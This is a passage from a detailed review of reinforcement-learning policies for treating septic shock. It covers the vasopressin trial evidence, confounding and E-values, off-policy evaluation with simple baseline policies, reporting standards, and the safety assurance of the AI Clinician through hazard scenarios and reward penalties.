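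Another problem is that the Boston data seem to miss many patients on ventilators. Only 1 per cent of patients were recorded as being on one when shock began, and fewer than one in ten at any time. Yet in Komorowski and colleagues' cohort from the same hospital, which included many patients without shock, 55 per cent needed a ventilator within 72 hours. Differences between the patients can't plausibly explain so large a gap, so it probably comes from how the researchers extracted the data. If so, a program that uses this variable would treat many ventilated patients in Boston as if they were breathing on their own.

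Missing data can also make a rare patient look common. Choi and colleagues tested their policy on 14,875 eICU patients and found that whole columns of measurements were missing. They filled these gaps with the median, because their usual method, which uses values from similar patients, was impractical with so much data missing. They consider this choice conservative, and it does avoid inventing extreme values. But if a hospital didn't supply bilirubin, the 28-year-old woman would be given a typical value, which would hide her liver failure. In the earlier distance calculation, her distance from the centre of her state would fall from 6.5 to about 4.1, slightly less than a typical patient's.

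The policy's average survival gain of 7 points in eICU was also less certain than it looked. Choi and colleagues report a t statistic of 416 for it, but they drew 2,000 random halves of the same data and treated the results as separate observations. Dividing the 7-point difference by the spread of 0.75 points and multiplying by the square root of 2,000 gives almost exactly that number. The statistic therefore grows with the number of resamples, and drawing 200,000 random halves would make it ten times as large without adding any patients.

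### A learned rule for vasopressin

Kalimouttou and colleagues' study offers the best comparison of a learned policy with trial evidence, because a large trial on a similar question followed it. The program makes one yes-or-no decision each hour for up to 120 hours. Its reward combines survival in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. Because the program chooses between two actions, it has far more examples of each than a program that chooses among 25.

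In the three external collections of 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals, the rule recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31 per cent. The rule also recommended starting vasopressin at lower doses of norepinephrine than doctors did. After statistical adjustment, the odds of death in hospital were 19 per cent lower when care agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent interval 0.73 to 0.91). This is roughly the difference between a mortality of 40 per cent and one of 35 per cent. Agreement with the rule was also associated with about half the odds of needing dialysis or a similar treatment.

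The researchers compared the rule with the doctors' action hour by hour, so agreement includes hours in which both held back vasopressin and doesn't simply mean giving it early. Among the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors started it, only 14 per cent got it in the recommended hour.

Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result away. Their measure, the E-value, is

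$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

where *RR* is the relative risk, inverted if it is below 1. For common outcomes, the square root of the odds ratio is a standard approximation to the relative risk. An odds ratio of 0.81 gives an *RR* of 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11, and an E-value of 1.46. So a factor that is 1.46 times as common where care departed from the rule, and that raises the risk of death 1.46 times, could account for the whole association. For the weaker end of the interval, 0.91, a factor of about 1.27 would be enough to remove statistical significance.

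In intensive care, an unrecorded factor could easily have an effect that large. The danger sign in the example above raised mortality sixfold in untreated patients and the chance of treatment ninefold. The program's data didn't include where the infection was or how soon a surgeon drained or removed it, and either could matter this much. Kalimouttou and colleagues also suggest that earlier vasopressin may reflect closer monitoring by an attentive team. If so, the patients did better because of the team, and a program that recommends the drug wouldn't make other teams more attentive.

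The researchers ran two further checks for hidden bias. The first tested whether agreement with the rule was associated with dying in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered time block, which no treatment should affect. It found no clear association (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44), but hidden severity wouldn't affect this outcome either, so the check couldn't detect the most likely bias. The second tested a policy of starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock, and also found no clear association with mortality (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This result does not support the idea that early vasopressin helps patients in general, so any benefit of the rule would have to come from choosing the right patient or the right hour.

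The association was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, used two-hour steps, or gave every part of the reward the same weight. Each change produces a different rule, so a real effect could weaken in some of these analyses. But several designs were reasonable for the same records, and only some would have produced a significant association.

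Kalimouttou and colleagues said that their rule needed randomised trials before bedside use. A comment in CHEST Physician went further and concluded that "outcomes are better when vasopressin is started earlier".

### The trial of earlier vasopressin

Ithan Peltan and colleagues published a randomised trial of vasopressin timing in *JAMA* in October 2026. According to BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, a copy of the registry entry, the trial began in February 2024, more than a year before the learned rule appeared, so it wasn't a response to the rule. A summary from the University of Aberdeen describes it as a cluster-randomised crossover trial. Each hospital in such a trial first recommends one strategy, chosen at random, and later switches to the other. Researchers can then compare patients treated under each strategy in the same hospital, so permanent differences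 between hospitals have little influence.

The trial compared two strategies, which recommended adding vasopressin when the total dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg of norepinephrine per kg per minute. It had 3,959 patients (HealthDay, 2026). After 28 days, 31.8 per cent had died under the lower threshold and 33.0 per cent under the higher one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier vasopressin did not improve any other outcome, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026).

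The strategies did change treatment, and they came close to the contrast in Kalimouttou and colleagues' study:

| | Share of patients given vasopressin | Median norepinephrine when vasopressin starts |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in the external records | 31% | 0.37 |
| Learned rule's recommendation | 87% | 0.20 |
| Trial, higher threshold | 42.7% | 0.34 |
| Trial, lower threshold | 68.0% | 0.14 |

The trial's figures for vasopressin use cover the patients whose treatment was most likely to differ between the strategies, and its norepinephrine doses include other vasopressors, converted to equivalent amounts. Even so, the higher threshold resembles what doctors did in the records, and the lower one starts vasopressin at a smaller norepinephrine dose than the learned rule typically would. If the lower mortality in the records came simply from starting vasopressin earlier, the trial should have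 found some reduction in mortality.

The trial's 1.2-point difference in death rates is uncertain by roughly 3 percentage points either way from chance alone, if each strategy covered about half of the patients. Randomising hospitals instead of individual patients usually adds to this uncertainty. The true effect could therefore range from about 4 points fewer deaths to about 2 points more. The choice of strategy also changed whether a patient got vasopressin in only about one case in four. If the whole difference came from those patients, it would be nearly 5 points among them, but the uncertainty would be about four times as large too. The trial therefore weakens the case for earlier vasopressin as a general strategy but does not rule out a modest benefit.

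The trial's result doesn't refute the learned rule, because the trial tested fixed thresholds instead. A fixed threshold depends only on the dose of other vasopressors, while the learned rule relies mostly on time since the onset of shock, SOFA score, norepinephrine dose and lactate. Two patients on 0.15 of norepinephrine would both get vasopressin under the lower threshold, but the learned rule might recommend it now for one and only later for the other. Suppose early vasopressin lowers mortality by 6 points in half of patients and raises it by 6 in the rest. A fixed threshold would then show no average benefit, but a rule that identified the right half would save three lives in every hundred patients.

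This defence is limited because the rule recommends vasopressin at some point for 87 per cent of patients, so it can't be protecting half of them from harm by withholding the drug. Most of its advantage would have to come from timing, and the records give little direct evidence that the hour it chooses is better than a nearby one. Hidden confounding seems a more likely explanation for much of the association, since even a weak hidden factor would be enough to produce it. Only a trial comparing the learned rule with usual care or a fixed threshold could settle this.

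The dialysis result needs similar caution. In the records, patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had half the odds of needing dialysis. In the trial, patients under both strategies had a median of 29 days without it. But most patients in septic shock never need dialysis, so the median can stay the same even if a treatment prevents it in some of those who would otherwise need it.

### Trials of learned policies

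Published evaluations of learned sepsis policies still rely on past records. The AI Clinician's developers wrote in 2019 that it was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needed prospective testing, and later groups have said much the same of their own policies. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, El Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) described bedside decision support of this kind as "still far from reality". None of the policies described so far has a randomised result to support it, though a small or unpublished trial may exist.

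*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, concludes that most outputs of such programs should be treated as hypotheses, not prescriptions. Trials can test simplified versions of those hypotheses, as the vasopressin trial did. The AI Clinician's main hypothesis was that patients need less fluid and more vasopressor. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues cited a small trial whose results all pointed towards a benefit from restricting fluid. But according to *Arise fluids* (2026), the largest trial of restrictive fluids in early septic shock found no effect on mortality, and investigators stopped it because it was unlikely to show a benefit. As with vasopressin, restricting fluid only for selected patients might still help, but no trial has tested the AI Clinician's way of selecting them.

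*Arise fluids* also points out that replacing fluid with vasopressors can increase demand for beds in intensive care, where hospitals usually give vasopressors. The AI Clinician learned only from patients who already had an intensive care bed, and its reward doesn't account for bed use. A trial in a crowded hospital could therefore find that the policy delays care for other patients, which the treated patients' records wouldn't show.

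Software is less of an obstacle to a trial of a learned policy than it used to be. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a pilot planned for 300 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, in which the electronic record system randomises patients to early or standard vasopressin. The system bases the timing on the norepinephrine dose, but in principle it could use a learned recommendation instead. The pilot mainly aims to show that the software can produce two groups that start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses.

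Recruiting enough patients is a harder problem. If the true difference between two strategies were the 1.2 percentage points that Peltan and colleagues observed, a trial with individual randomisation would need about 24,000 patients per strategy to detect it reliably. Even a trial that large would provide little evidence about rare patients. If one patient in a thousand resembles the 28-year-old woman, a trial with 48,000 patients would include about 48 like her, and one the size of the vasopressin trial would include about four.

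## Published guidance for judging a learned treatment policy

Without such trials, doctors and reviewers have to judge learned policies from retrospective papers. In January 2019, Gottesman and colleagues published guidelines in *Nature Medicine* that give readers three questions to ask:

- Does the program have every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions?
- How large is the effective sample behind the evaluation?
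- Will the program behave as intended with future patients?

Three of the seven authors, Matthieu Komorowski, Aldo Faisal and Leo Anthony Celi, also built the AI Clinician, which the same journal had published shortly before. They cite it as an application of reinforcement learning but don't answer the three questions for it.

### Variables, sample size and rewards

Missing variables can leave an analysis confounded by severity. A reader can check a paper's list of variables for obvious omissions, such as earlier treatment. Identifying relevant variables that the database doesn't record takes a doctor who knows what the clinical team considers when choosing a dose.

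Even a large cohort can have a small effective sample. In the guidelines' example, it was a few dozen out of 3,855 patients. The effective sample is larger for policies that stay close to what doctors did, so Gottesman and colleagues expect learning from records to be most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments.

Suppose each of the 3,855 patients has 13 treatment steps, and the policy agrees with the doctors at each step independently. With 95 per cent agreement, the doctors' treatment would match the policy at every step for about 1,980 patients. With 80 per cent agreement, it would match for only about 210, and with 50 per cent, probably for none. The AI Clinician's fluid dose matched the doctors' only 36 per cent of the time, so its policy was more than a small refinement of their practice.

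But a policy that rarely departs from doctors' decisions can change outcomes less. If its few departures lowered mortality from 20 to 19 per cent, a mortality estimate from 1,980 patients would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, nearly as large as the gain. The records might then be enough to rule out a large harm from the policy, but not to confirm its benefit.

Even with complete data and a perfect evaluation, a program can learn the wrong thing from its reward. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a program rewarded only for reaching a blood pressure target might give harmful amounts of vasopressor. A policy may also fail at another hospital, or at the same one a year later if standards of treatment change. Gottesman and colleagues recommend examining what a policy has learned before relying on it.

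Riachi and colleagues describe a more specific check for programs that get rewards during treatment as well as at the end. The extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they have the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ is any score of the patient's condition. Over a whole stay, the discounted sum adds each intermediate score once and subtracts it once, so these scores cancel. If the final state has a score of zero, the total is −Φ of the starting state, whatever treatment the patient gets.

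Raghu and colleagues' rewards based on SOFA and lactate don't have this form. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps by 3 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next three, ending where it started. Before discounting, the lactate term subtracts 2.0 for the jump and adds 1.5 for each fall, a net gain of about 2.6 on a scale where survival is worth 15. A patient with steady lactate gains nothing from this term, so training could in principle favor treatment that leads to a sharp rise in lactate and a slow fall over treatment that keeps it steady.

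### Simple policies as controls

Another way to test an evaluation is to see whether an absurd policy would pass it. Zhiyao Luo and colleagues did this in *Position* (2024), running 17,550 evaluations on sepsis records from MIMIC-III that combined ten policies, nine measures, 13 patient groups, three rewards and five random starts. Four of the policies came from reinforcement learning and one from a network that imitated doctors. The other five followed simple rules, such as giving random doses, no drugs, or the highest dose of both drugs.

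The best policy depended on the reward. Deep Q-learning ranked first most often with a reward based on NEWS2, a bedside score of how ill a patient is. Conservative Q-learning ranked first most often with a reward for survival alone. Imitation outperformed all four reinforcement learning methods with the SOFA and lactate reward. Some of this variation is expected because each reward defines success differently.

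That doesn't explain how well the simple rules did. The table shows some results for the NEWS2 reward on the full test set, where values closer to zero are better. The patients' actual average under their doctors was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Highest dose of both drugs | −4.62 | −0.19 |
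| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-learning | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |

Random doses scored higher than the doctors and three of the four reinforcement learning policies under weighted importance sampling. Every policy scored far higher than the doctors under the doubly robust estimate, and giving every patient the highest dose of both drugs came second. That policy would kill patients, so a good score from the same estimate is very weak evidence for a learned policy.

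Batch-constrained Q-learning scored almost the same as a policy of giving no drugs. Its doses were also about as far from the doctors' doses as the no-drug policy's were, so it had probably learned to recommend very little treatment. A reader could easily have missed this without the no-drug policy for comparison.

The four methods ranked differently again when judged by how closely they matched doctors' doses. Implicit Q-learning, another conservative method, was the closest match but had the worst score by weighted importance sampling. Deep Q-learning had nearly the best score and matched the doctors least.

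These results arise partly from errors in estimating how often doctors choose each dose. The evaluation needs these probabilities, and Luo and colleagues found that their model of doctors' choices tended to be least accurate where it gave small probabilities. If doctors choose a dose 2 per cent of the time and the model estimates 1 per cent, the patient's weight in the evaluation doubles. Luo and colleagues tried a standard correction for such errors, but it made the largest weights even larger, and some simple rules still scored higher than the doctors.

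Under the published guidance, every study should include two kinds of baseline. The first is a set of simple treatment rules, used to check the evaluation method. If any of these rules scores higher than the doctors, the method is suspect. The second is a network that imitates doctors, which shows whether reinforcement learning adds anything to copying what they already do.

An evaluation can pass both tests and still overrate a learned policy, because only the learned policy seeks out doses with overestimated values.

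Luo and colleagues also report a result favouring reinforcement learning. Among patients whose NEWS2 scores fell quickly but fluctuated, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90 by weighted importance sampling, compared with −3.01 for imitation and −3.41 for the doctors. They see this as a sign that learned policies could help particular groups. But this was one of 12 groups, and membership depended on how a patient's condition changed over the stay, so a doctor starting treatment couldn't know which patients belonged to it.

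### Choosing between candidate policies

Developers usually train many candidate policies with different settings, then pick one. They can't check a policy against known outcomes in patients left out of training, as they would a prediction model, because nobody knows how those patients would have fared under it. In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) compared several off-policy evaluation methods as substitutes on a sepsis task. Fitted Q-evaluation ranked the candidates best but needed the most computing, so Tang and Wiens suggest first discarding weak candidates with a method that needs less.

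To choose the best of several candidate policies, the estimates only have to be in the right order. A method that overestimates every policy's value by 20 points still ranks the best one first, so a good ranking doesn't mean that the top policy's estimated value is accurate.

Fitted Q-evaluation also has its own settings to choose, such as the size of the network. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that simulators have the same problem. Importance sampling needs fewer choices, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of treatment steps.

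Picking the policy with the highest score also favors policies whose scores are too high by chance. If 500 equally good policies had independent estimates with a standard error of 5 points, the top-scoring one would look about 15 points better than it is. Real candidates share patients and training data, so the overestimate is usually smaller. The AI Clinician's developers chose the policy with the highest lower confidence bound, a method Riachi and colleagues trace to earlier advice from Gottesman's group.

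After choosing the best-scoring policy from several candidates, researchers should evaluate it on patients whose data played no part in the choice. The AI Clinician's developers did this with patients from other hospitals.

### What reporting standards cover

General standards for clinical AI only partly apply to a learned treatment policy. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models. It covers the data source, patient selection, missing values, performance in different groups and access to the code, which a paper on a sepsis policy should also report. But a policy's value depends on what would have happened with different doses, which researchers cannot observe as they can a predicted outcome. TRIPOD+AI has no items on the effective sample size of an off-policy evaluation or on how often similar patients in the data received the recommended doses.

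DECIDE-AI (2022) is a reporting guideline for early studies in which clinicians use a decision-support system with real patients. Under it, researchers report who used the system, how closely users followed its advice, what errors occurred, and whether those errors caused harm. This information is useful for judging a dosing program, but it is available only after doctors start using the program.

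A study can also score well on a general quality scale despite a serious error. *Data pipeline quality* (van Twist, van Winden and colleagues, 2026) presents a 75-point scale for medical algorithms and the data behind them. Preprocessing is worth three points, and a study with a flawed method loses half of them. A sepsis study that pairs doses with measurements taken afterwards could lose only 1.5 points on that item and still be rated high quality, which requires 60 points.

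The closest thing to a standard for learned treatment policies is a proposal by Yunfan Zhao from September 2026. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao recommends an "evidence card" for each study. Among other things, it would list:

- any variables that are not available when the doctor decides;
- results from at least two kinds of off-policy evaluation, with the effective sample size;
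- the share of recommendations without reliable support;
- policies that the developers rejected, and the conditions under which the chosen one becomes unacceptable;
- the furthest stage of testing reached, from retrospective analysis to monitored use.

Zhao recommends that researchers check support separately for clinically important states, because millions of records can still contain almost no evidence about a rare dose in a rare state. If 9,990 of 10,000 recommendations have good support, the overall figure is 99.9 per cent, even if the other ten include all those for patients with a failing liver.

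Zhao also advises against expressing absolute limits on treatment only as large negative rewards, because the program can trade them off against other gains. In the earlier example, data from five patients put treatment B 40 points ahead of treatment A, so a 30-point penalty would not have stopped the program from choosing B.

These requirements are sensible, but they come from one researcher. Clinicians and statisticians do not yet seem to have agreed on a standard specific to reinforcement learning in intensive care.

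### How often studies follow the advice

No review seems to have counted how many sepsis studies answer the three questions from 2019 or include a random policy. The available reviews suggest that evaluation is the main weakness. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (2024), Otten, Jagesar and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2022 and found 18 journal articles and 18 conference papers on reinforcement learning in intensive care. All the articles reported that their programs outperformed doctors, but only on past records. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high in every article, mainly because of the evaluation. The uniform success is not reassuring, because random doses can also beat doctors in some of these evaluations.

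*Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,263 studies from 2020 to 2024, of which 40 used reinforcement learning. Only 16 per cent of all the studies referred to a reporting standard, although the share rose from 14 per cent in 2021 to 23 per cent by 2024. Twenty-five studies, or 2 per cent, had reached real-time testing or a later stage. These figures cover all kinds of AI, so the reinforcement learning studies may have done better or worse.

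Berkhout and colleagues also found that the risk of bias was unclear in 25 per cent of the studies that cited a standard and in 43 per cent of the others. The standards may have helped, or more careful researchers may have been more likely to use them. The reviewers assessed bias with a tool for prediction models, which wasn't designed to detect problems such as a small effective sample.

Tang and colleagues found an error in the timing of measurements and doses in 80 per cent of the sepsis papers they checked.

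Some recent studies follow more of the advice. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, trained a steroid-dosing policy on MIMIC-IV and tested it on eICU. *Smart Imitator*, which covers sepsis and type 2 diabetes, compares its policies with baseline models on several measures. Sun and Tang reported effective sample sizes for every policy they compared. The R-LLMC researchers did too, although theirs mainly showed how weak the estimate was.

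The main checks differ in the errors they can detect:

| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors review the list of variables | Known influences on treatment that the program lacks | Impressions that doctors act on without noticing |
| Effective sample size | An estimate based on a handful of patients | Hidden confounding |
| Random, no-drug and highest-dose policies | An evaluation that gives bad policies good scores | Overestimated doses that only a learned policy seeks out |
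| Imitation of doctors | A learned policy that is no better than copying | Errors that distort both scores |
| Several rewards and evaluation methods | A result that depends on one choice | Flaws in the records that affect every version |
| Fresh patients for the final score | Luck in choosing among candidates | Bias present in both sets of records |
| Support checked by patient group | Doses with few examples in an important group | Rare patients whom the program places in a common group |
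| Reporting checklist | Missing information about methods | A flawed method that the paper describes in full |

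## The safety assurance analysis of the AI Clinician

Most of these checks test whether a policy's average value is believable. Safety assurance, which engineers developed for systems such as railways and nuclear plants, starts from specific ways a system could hurt someone. In 2022, safety engineers from the University of York and the AI Clinician's developers applied this approach to the program.

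### Hazards, requirements and evidence

Engineers first list the hazards, or situations that could lead to harm if uncontrolled. For each hazard, they set a requirement, gather evidence that the system meets it, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The written argument and its evidence are called a safety case.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, adapted this approach to programs that learn from data. Their method, AMLAS, has six stages:

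- defining what the program does within the larger system;
- turning hazards into requirements for the program;
- managing the data;
- training the model;
- verifying that the model meets the requirements;
- deploying it and testing it in place.

Developers repeat earlier stages when a later one exposes a problem. They also have to state how much risk is acceptable, for example by comparing it with current practice, an existing standard or expert judgement.

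Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning and expect reinforcement learning to benefit mostly from the parts on requirements and data. Nobody has a list of correct doses for sepsis, but doctors can agree that some doses are plainly wrong.

### Four hazardous scenarios

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four such cases, covering too much and too little of each treatment. They based the definitions on the literature and clinicians' opinions, then counted how often each case occurred in 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to whether a patient has too little or too much fluid. Pressures are in mm Hg and vasopressor doses in µg per kg per minute.

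| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous choice | Times the condition arose | Doctors made the hazardous choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| B | Mean blood pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C | Mean blood pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
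| D | Mean blood pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid retained | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 37% |

The AI Clinician chose the hazardous option less often than doctors in scenarios A, B and D, at a range of blood pressure thresholds. In scenario C the difference was not statistically significant. With only 661 cases, the test would have missed a difference of less than about 5 percentage points.

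The significance tests treat every data point as independent, but each patient contributes nearly 60 on average. The data points are probably hourly, because there are almost exactly four times as many of them as there are four-hour steps in the 2018 cohort. One patient whose blood pressure stayed low all night could therefore count ten times, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

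It's hard to believe that doctors made a dangerous mistake in more than half of the cases in scenario A. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to have low SOFA scores and low lactate, so the doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some untreated patients were probably dying, although the researchers tried to exclude those whose treatment had been limited. In scenario B, patients with bleeding around the brain sometimes need unusually high blood pressure. The hazard rate therefore includes defensible decisions as well as errors, and a program with a lower rate than doctors hasn't necessarily made fewer errors.

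The timing of the data could also make doctors look worse. Festor and colleagues extracted their records as the 2018 program's were extracted, with each dose paired with measurements from the same period. Patients whose blood pressure rose after norepinephrine could therefore drop out of scenario A, which would make the share of untreated patients too high. Shorter periods would reduce this error but not remove it.

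### Retraining with penalties

An engineer on the project, Yan Jia, had pointed out that the AI Clinician had no fixed rules against obviously dangerous choices, according to University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022). The team responded by changing the reward. Whenever a recorded decision met one of the four definitions, the program lost 30 points:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - 30\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the decision meets a hazard definition}]$$

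The last factor is 1 if the decision is hazardous and 0 otherwise. The researchers found by trial and error that 30 was large enough to alter the policy. They then retrained the program with Q-learning.

| | Hazardous choices | Share of all data points | Reduction compared with doctors | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% | | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | 6.6% | 99.5 |
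| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | 11.9% | 90 |

The retrained policy recommended low-dose vasopressors more often, which Festor and colleagues interpret as a way to correct untreated low blood pressure. They conclude that the penalties made the program safer without seriously reducing its performance.

By the study's definitions, the improvement is real but small. The totals also allow a rough estimate for scenario A. Doctors made 6,859 hazardous choices in the other three scenarios combined. If the retrained program made no more than that in those scenarios, as the reported comparisons imply, at least 12,070 of its 18,929 hazardous choices were in scenario A. It therefore still recommended little or no treatment in at least 41 per cent of cases with a mean pressure below 55. The same calculation gives at least 45 per cent for the original program.

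One reason may be that averaging across the patients in a state can shrink the penalty. Suppose that doctors withheld treatment 100 times in some state, and the patient's pressure was below 55 on 20 of those occasions. The 30-point penalty then averages only 6 points. If withholding treatment otherwise scores 10 points higher than a small dose of norepinephrine, the program still recommends it for everyone in the state, including the patients with very low pressure. This could affect the 28-year-old woman with a failing liver. If her pressure is 50 but most patients in her nearest state have normal pressure, the average penalty for withholding treatment there is small.

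A separate check on each recommendation would avoid the dilution. Software could compare the patient's own measurements with the four definitions and block any dose that matched, which would cut the 18,929 hazardous choices to zero. But it would also block doses that are right for an exceptional patient, such as one who needs high blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage. A warning that the doctor can overrule may be the better compromise.

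The estimated values can't show that the policy performed as well after retraining. If survival and death still score +100 and −100, the doctors' value of 0 means that about half of their patients died, whereas fewer than one in five in the 2018 Boston cohort died within 90 days. Festor and colleagues say the 0 excludes penalties, so penalties don't explain the discrepancy. The original policy's value of 99.5 would mean almost no deaths. The middle half of its bootstrap estimates runs from 99.5 to 99.5, and this lack of spread is more likely to come from the evaluation's dependence on a few patients than from a precise measurement of survival.

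The hazard counts don't depend on that evaluation, because they only require checking what the program recommends for each recorded patient. But the researchers counted hazards in the same records that they used to train the program and choose the penalty, so the reduction might be smaller in new patients.

### Sudden jumps in vasopressor dose

None of the four scenarios covers the change from one dose to the next. The body clears norepinephrine within minutes, so a sudden large increase can cause dangerously high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm, and a sudden drop can make blood pressure collapse. Doctors therefore change the dose gradually. Choudhary and colleagues point out that nothing keeps the changes gradual when a program chooses each dose from the patient's current state alone. Noise in the program's estimates makes abrupt changes more likely, because two similar states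 can have very different recommended doses by chance.

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, studied this hazard in a different program, a deep Q-network. Its rewards were based on survival and on changes in SOFA score and lactate, like those Raghu and colleagues used in 2017.

Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant went through each step of treatment, asking what would happen if someone omitted it or did it unnecessarily, late or wrongly. For vasopressors, they identified six hazards, including giving none, giving the wrong drug and changing the dose suddenly. They then found 19 possible causes of a sudden dose change. Some were unrelated to the AI Clinician, such as a kinked line or a nurse's miscalculation. Others were faults in its design that a doctor might fail to catch.

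They counted a dose change of more than 0.75 µg per kg per minute between two consecutive steps as hazardous, and looked for the largest change in each of 2,160 test patients.

| Policy | Patients with a hazardous jump | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 | 3% |
| Original deep Q-network | 756 | 35% |
| Modified deep Q-network | 170 | 8% |

The modified program had two changes. Its state included the change from the previous dose, so the program could take recent treatment into account. Training also added a penalty for large jumps:

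$$\lambda_2 \max\big(|\Delta_{\text{dose}}| - 0.75,\; 0\big)$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{dose}}$ is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of the penalty. The share of patients with a hazardous jump fell by more than three quarters.

This is the clearest success of safety assurance in this field. Researchers had already published the original design and checked whether its recommendations looked sensible, and an average value would not have shown that a third of patients faced a dangerous jump. They found the problem by checking for a specific known danger, which led to a targeted repair.

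The requirement was loose, however. Jia and colleagues said the rate of sudden changes should be "close to clinician practice" and judged that the modified program met this, though its rate was nearly three times the doctors'. A numerical limit, fixed before testing, would have made it harder to interpret the requirement so generously.

The threshold of 0.75 also misses some steep dose increases. The program's five dose levels have medians of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from 0 to 0.786 counts as hazardous, but a jump from 0.04 to 0.786 does not, because the change is only 0.746, even though the dose rises almost twentyfold. Some of the improvement could come from patients who now get a tiny dose before the same steep rise. Counting jumps at several thresholds would show whether this happened.

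### Hazards that nobody listed

A list of hazards is particularly useful for rare patients. If one patient in ten thousand has a mean pressure of 50 and the program recommends no treatment, her case barely affects the policy's average value, but it appears in the count for scenario A. Reviewers can then look at her record. They need only a measurement and the scenario's definition to find her, even if the data contain no comparable patients.

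The four tests miss dangerous recommendations that fit none of their definitions. In Ji and colleagues' replication, for example, the program recommended 848 ml of fluid over four hours and a vasopressor at 0.13 for a heart bypass patient whose doctors were trying to remove fluid. This recommendation would have passed all four tests. The fluid rate, 212 ml an hour, is below the limit in scenario D, and the vasopressor dose is far below the limit in scenario B.

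Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of scenarios may appear arbitrary and that a finished system would need many more, such as scenarios about giving fluid to patients with heart failure, fluid in the lungs or severe lung injury. They reply that developers can keep adding scenarios as they discover them. This is reasonable, and other safety-critical industries work this way, but someone has to think of each new scenario and have the data needed to detect it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid that patients lose through the skin and breath, which electronic records don't capture. A program might recommend more fluid for a patient who the doctor can see already has too much.

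Two of the AI Clinician's developers, Anthony Gordon and Matthieu Komorowski, helped choose the scenarios, and doctors and engineers with no stake in the program might have chosen different ones. One scenario was excessive fluid, and the program was already known to recommend less fluid than doctors gave. No scenario covered an unnecessary vasopressor at a low or moderate dose, although the program recommends vasopressors more often than doctors give them and the retraining increased its use of low doses. Jia's team had listed unnecessary vasopressors as a hazard a year earlier.

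The list can also miss faults in the data. For example, none of the four scenarios tests for the error in the timing of measurements and doses that Tang and colleagues described four years later.

### What regulators would want to see

In England, two National Health Service standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require a safety case for health software. Jia and colleagues outlined one for their program, whose overall claim is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors is controlled. They completed the argument only for sudden changes in vasopressor dose and left the arguments about fluids and the other vasopressor hazards for later. A hospital would need all of these arguments, along with evidence about staff training, infusion pumps and how doctors use the advice.

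The two standards assume that programmers write out what the software does, so they fit poorly with a program that learns its behaviour from data. Jia and colleagues wrote in 2021 that regulators had no agreed approach to machine learning in healthcare. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed to oversee such products from assurance before sale to monitoring in use. Festor and colleagues think AMLAS could supply much of the evidence needed before sale.

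The study by Festor and colleagues covers only part of the AMLAS process. They concentrated on requirements and retraining, did not address data management or testing in the field, and call their approach "necessary but not sufficient". *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the full process.

### Where the AI Clinician stands

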